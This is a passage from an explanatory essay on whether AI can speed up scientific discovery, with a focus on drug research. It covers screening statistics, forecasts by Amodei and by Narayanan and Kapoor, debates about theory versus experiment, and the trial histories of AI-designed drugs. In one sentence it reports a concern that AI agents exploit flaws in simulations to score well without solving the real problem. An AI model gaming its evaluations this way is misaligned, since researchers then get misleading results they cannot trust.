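where ρ is the correlation between test scores and true values, and m(N) is the expected top score among N compounds. The top score rises very slowly, from about 3.24 standard deviations for 1,000 compounds to 3.85 for 10,000.

| Compounds tested | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

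Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps more than testing ten times as many compounds, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 helps about as much as testing a thousand times as many. The advantage shrinks for tests that are already good. In this simplified version, a gain of 0.1 helps more than testing ten times as many compounds only if the correlation starts below about 0.53.

In drug research, a "model" can be a dish of cells, a mouse or a computer program that stands in for the patient. Adding more models helps little if they share a flaw. If ten kinds of cultured cell all lack the liver enzyme that makes a compound poisonous, the compound will look safe in all ten. One model that contains the enzyme is more useful than all ten. Similarly, a program that can screen a billion compounds overnight adds little if its scores are only loosely related to what happens in patients.

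AI might improve this correlation as well as increase the amount of screening, but nobody can measure the improvement without results from patients, which arrive slowly. It is also unclear how much of Eroom's law comes from poor tests. Tomašev and colleagues point to more expensive clinical trials and the growing number of good existing drugs that a new one has to beat.

### A century of biology in a decade

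Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. He uses the term for millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and can both analyse data and direct experiments.

He lists five factors that would still limit such a system: the speed of the outside world, a possible lack of data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and physical laws. He expects the system to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by developing tests on cultured cells to replace animal tests.

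His case for a tenfold gain rests on the history of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many came years after they became possible, and many don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

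In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei is very sceptical that AI could produce 100 years of scientific progress in one year, because experiments and new equipment take time and researchers have to repeat them with changes some minimum number of times. He is nevertheless open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. These views are consistent if most of the gain comes from running projects in parallel, which increases the number of discoveries without making the first one arrive much sooner.

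His main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists now use to edit genes. He writes that people had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see its use. The history only partly supports him. Japanese researchers noticed the repeated stretches of DNA in 1987, when nobody knew what they did. In the early 2000s Francisco Mojica compared the DNA between the repeats with public databases, found matches to viruses, and proposed that CRISPR was part of an immune system. An AI system might have done that sooner, once enough virus sequences were available. But researchers needed experiments on yoghurt bacteria to confirm the idea in 2007, and more experiments to identify the molecules that biologists turned into an editing tool in 2012.

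CRISPR also shows how long it can take to turn a tool into a treatment. Regulators approved the first CRISPR therapy, for inherited blood disorders, in late 2023, eleven years after the gene-editing tool appeared. Discovering ten such tools in the same year might have led to ten times as many therapies, but they would not necessarily have arrived sooner.

Amodei replies that very effective treatments get through trials quickly, and he thinks about a year per drug is achievable. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* objects that he conflates a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass, but hospitals still have to run the trial. The essay adds that companies hesitate to pay for large trials of chronic disease treatments even when good animal models exist, as they do for osteoporosis. It also argues that AI will need detailed data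 from small, early human studies before it can design much better drugs.

This objection is strongest for diseases that develop slowly. A decade is long enough for several successive trials of an infection treatment that works within weeks, but for only two successive trials that each follow patients for five years. Amodei's estimate is easier to believe for tools and laboratory discoveries, which need no patients.

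Others think Amodei is too cautious. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts anyone can be confident that most of Amodei's bottlenecks are unavoidable. This is a fair challenge to any fixed limit on speed, but Amodei already expects AI to get around many of them, and his forecast depends on how long that takes.

### Learning outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor expect much slower change. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on what AI systems can do lie outside the systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan's slides, published by the World Bank, describe speed limits at every stage from inventing a method to getting people to use it. He argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, and points out that self-driving cars took decades.

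By this argument, an AI system has to practise in real laboratories to become good at running them. Some of what it needs to know isn't in any paper, and its mistakes there have worse consequences than mistakes in a chess game. Narayanan considers the consequences of errors as important as the difficulty of collecting data, and thinks they help explain why AI systems that write research reports have been more useful than ones that shop online.

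In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation she and Narayanan published, Cotra asked him what would happen if AI systems trained on games, code and simulations could transfer their skills to messy real tasks. Narayanan agreed that such transfer would count heavily against his view, as would truly convincing simulations. The evidence from robots is mixed, since flying skills learned in simulation transfer well to the real world but object-handling skills transfer less well.

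She also asked about an agent that could reliably plan a wedding but was too slow and expensive to sell. He said this would convince him too, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. At the time, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents reliable.

Her strongest objection is that AI could have its first dramatic consequences after working well in just one place, whereas replacing people in every job would take a long time because even the most cautious users would have to adopt it. She worries most that AI companies will use their systems mainly to develop better AI, so that outsiders notice little until the systems are very powerful. Narayanan said that evidence from inside the companies could change his mind, for example if they were letting AI systems lead teams and spend significant sums of money.

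Discovery fits her description better than his, because a single laboratory can discover a drug or a material without waiting for others to adopt AI. His argument applies more to later steps, such as persuading factories to use the material. Narayanan and Kapoor don't calculate how fast science could advance. Narayanan accepts that the speed-limit thesis isn't precise enough for a forecasting question, though he thinks people could test it by tracking a range of indicators. He expects AI to transform the economy gradually over decades, which is compatible with a tenfold gain in some laboratories.

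### More ideas than anyone can test

In July 2026, Google DeepMind described testing ideas as the new bottleneck in science. Its essay draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as a series of conjectures and refutations. AI systems now produce plausible conjectures easily, but refuting one usually takes equipment, materials and time. According to the essay, the gap between producing ideas and testing them is widening in most fields, but not in mathematics and computer science, where a computer can check conjectures.

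Tomašev and colleagues at the same company expect progress to be uneven for this reason. They would use simulations to filter ideas before testing, but not to replace the tests. One of their concerns is that AI agents are good at exploiting flaws in a simulation to score well without solving the real problem. An agent searching for a stable battery material could settle on the compound whose stability the simulation most overestimates.

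Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a year and one in 100 is right, so it makes one discovery a year. If AI gives it a million more ideas of the same quality, it still makes one. If AI ranks the ideas well enough that one in ten of those tested is right, it makes ten. The number of discoveries therefore depends on how well the AI chooses ideas as well as on how many the laboratory can test.

DeBardeleben raises a related objection to his own version of the argument. Choosing and checking ideas both involve reasoning, so AI should make them easier too. He replies that reasoning can't supply a measurement that nobody has made, and that some decisions need a person or institution that others can hold responsible. His first point is right about any single measurement, but it doesn't establish how many measurements a discovery needs.

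It is still uncertain how well AI can choose which hypotheses to test. DeBardeleben cites a benchmark on which even the better of two automatic methods for ranking hypotheses was far from reliable. A reader of Blekhman's essay suggests checking such rankings by testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the best ones. The halicin team did something similar, and the top-ranked molecules stopped bacteria far more often than the bottom-ranked ones. But the team's network had been trained on the same kind of test, and it is harder to rank ideas that nobody has tested in any form.

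More money would also speed up discovery. Google DeepMind points to a $100 million programme in which the US National Science Foundation is funding a network of automated laboratories. The company has also set up a laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London. Such spending raises throughput and shortens queues for equipment.

### Can theory replace experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fast minds would have to wait for some experiments, but expect them to need far fewer than people do. AI Safety Info (2023), a website that answers common questions about AI risk, takes a similar view. It argues that noticing the right hypothesis often requires almost as much information as becoming confident in it.

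Raising one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones to even odds against all the others combined takes about 20 bits of evidence. Going from even odds to 1,000 to 1 takes only about 10 more. But those last 10 bits have to come from data that the remaining hypotheses predict differently. The hospital records that fitted both story A and story B contained no such data, however many patients they covered.

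Both sites use general relativity as an example. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on theirs that careful thinkers could tell the theory was right before the eclipse measurements of 1919, because it explained Mercury's orbit. Einstein's own work partly supports them. In 1911 he predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by half the amount he later calculated. Astronomers set out to measure the bending in 1914, but the First World War stopped them. He corrected the figure in 1915 by completing the theory, without any eclipse data.

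But Einstein was working on a problem with unusually few unknowns. His theory had no quantity he could adjust to fit Mercury's orbit, so the match was strong evidence for it. A theory of how a drug affects the brain may involve thousands of reaction rates, and many combinations of them can fit the same results.

Another way to avoid a test is to build something that works whichever theory is true. The site's example is GPS satellites, which engineers designed to keep time either with or without Einstein's correction. This works well for one uncertainty with two possible answers, but with ten independent uncertainties of that kind, the device would have to handle 1,024 combinations. The site also notes that engineers think harder about space probes than about software because they can't easily fix a probe after launch. But they also test a probe's parts on the ground and know the relevant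 physics well.

AI Safety Info adds that a superintelligence could search all possible routes to a technology and take the one that needs the fewest experiments, even if people would have chosen another. This is probably the best argument on that side, since it doesn't assume that any particular experiment is unnecessary.

To design a tiny machine unlike anything in biology, an AI would need to know how its parts interact with one another and with their surroundings. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a forum post, argues that nobody has yet made enough of those measurements. Without them, it would also be hard to know which route needs the fewest experiments. The choice of route matters less when the goal itself takes a long time to test. Someone who wants a treatment that keeps people healthy for 20 years can choose among many molecules,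 but would still have to find out whether the chosen one works for that long.

### Drugs designed with AI

The first drugs designed with AI or simulation are now far enough along to show where the time savings are. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The company went from choosing the target to selecting a molecule for further development in about 18 months, and reached the first human trial after about 30 months. Those stages commonly take around five years.

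The human trials went at a more ordinary pace. Insilico first gave the drug to volunteers in late 2021 and announced its phase 2a results three years later. In that trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres on placebo. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, the trial's main purpose was to check safety, and lung capacity is a surrogate for how long patients live. The drug needs larger and longer trials to show whether it works.

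Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much closer to approval. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with Schrödinger, a company best known for software that simulates how strongly molecules bind to proteins, so physics-based simulation deserves much of the credit. The drugmaker Takeda agreed to buy zasocitinib in 2022 for 4 billion dollars upfront, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*.

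Takeda began its two main phase 3 trials, which enrolled 1,801 patients, in late 2023 and announced the first results in December 2025. In September 2026, Takeda announced that the FDA had accepted its application for priority review, with a decision due in the first quarter of 2027. If the FDA approves the drug then, approval will come more than four years after Takeda agreed to buy the molecule, which had already been designed.

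Simulation may have done more to improve zasocitinib than to speed up its development. Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that acts on the same protein, reached the market first, in 2022. In a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35 per cent of patients after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu. That is a large gain for patients, but one drug isn't enough to show that simulation usually produces better ones.

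In a broader count in 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in phase 1, better than the industry's usual rate. But in phase 2, where companies first learn whether a drug seems to work, only 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about average. The samples are small, but the pattern fits Scannell and Bosley's argument. AI seems to help chemists design molecules that the body tolerates, while choosing a target still depends on cells and animals that may not resemble the patient. Recursion, whose robots can run millions of cell experiments a week, dropped one of its most advanced drugs in 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

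Regulators have little reason to waive clinical trials. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre, argues that a model's prediction is not evidence that a drug will help patients, however sophisticated the model. It also argues that the FDA can't review every AI-generated medicine under an old template, and should reward AI tools that produce better evidence.

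Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much the savings so far speed up drug development overall. If a drug normally takes five years to reach human trials and another seven to finish them and get approval, halving the first stage cuts the total from 12 years to 9.5, which makes the whole process about 1.3 times faster.

### Research that runs on computers

In software and AI research, unlike drug research, most experiments run on computers, so the same machines that suggest an idea can often test it within minutes. As a mathematical example of how fast such a field can move, DeBardeleben gives the degree–diameter problem, the problem of finding the largest network in which each point has a limited number of connections and any two points are at most a certain number of steps apart. By 7 October 2026, people had replaced 192 records that year, in 80 of the 126 cases that a public table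 tracks, although this doesn't prove that AI caused the surge. He also reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday, and that the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached a record, perhaps partly because researchers had more computing power. But more experiments don't necessarily mean faster progress, and some AI experiments are slow. Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a laboratory can't run many such tests at once. Researchers usually try their ideas on small models first, which is much quicker, but some of the improvements they find disappear in large models.
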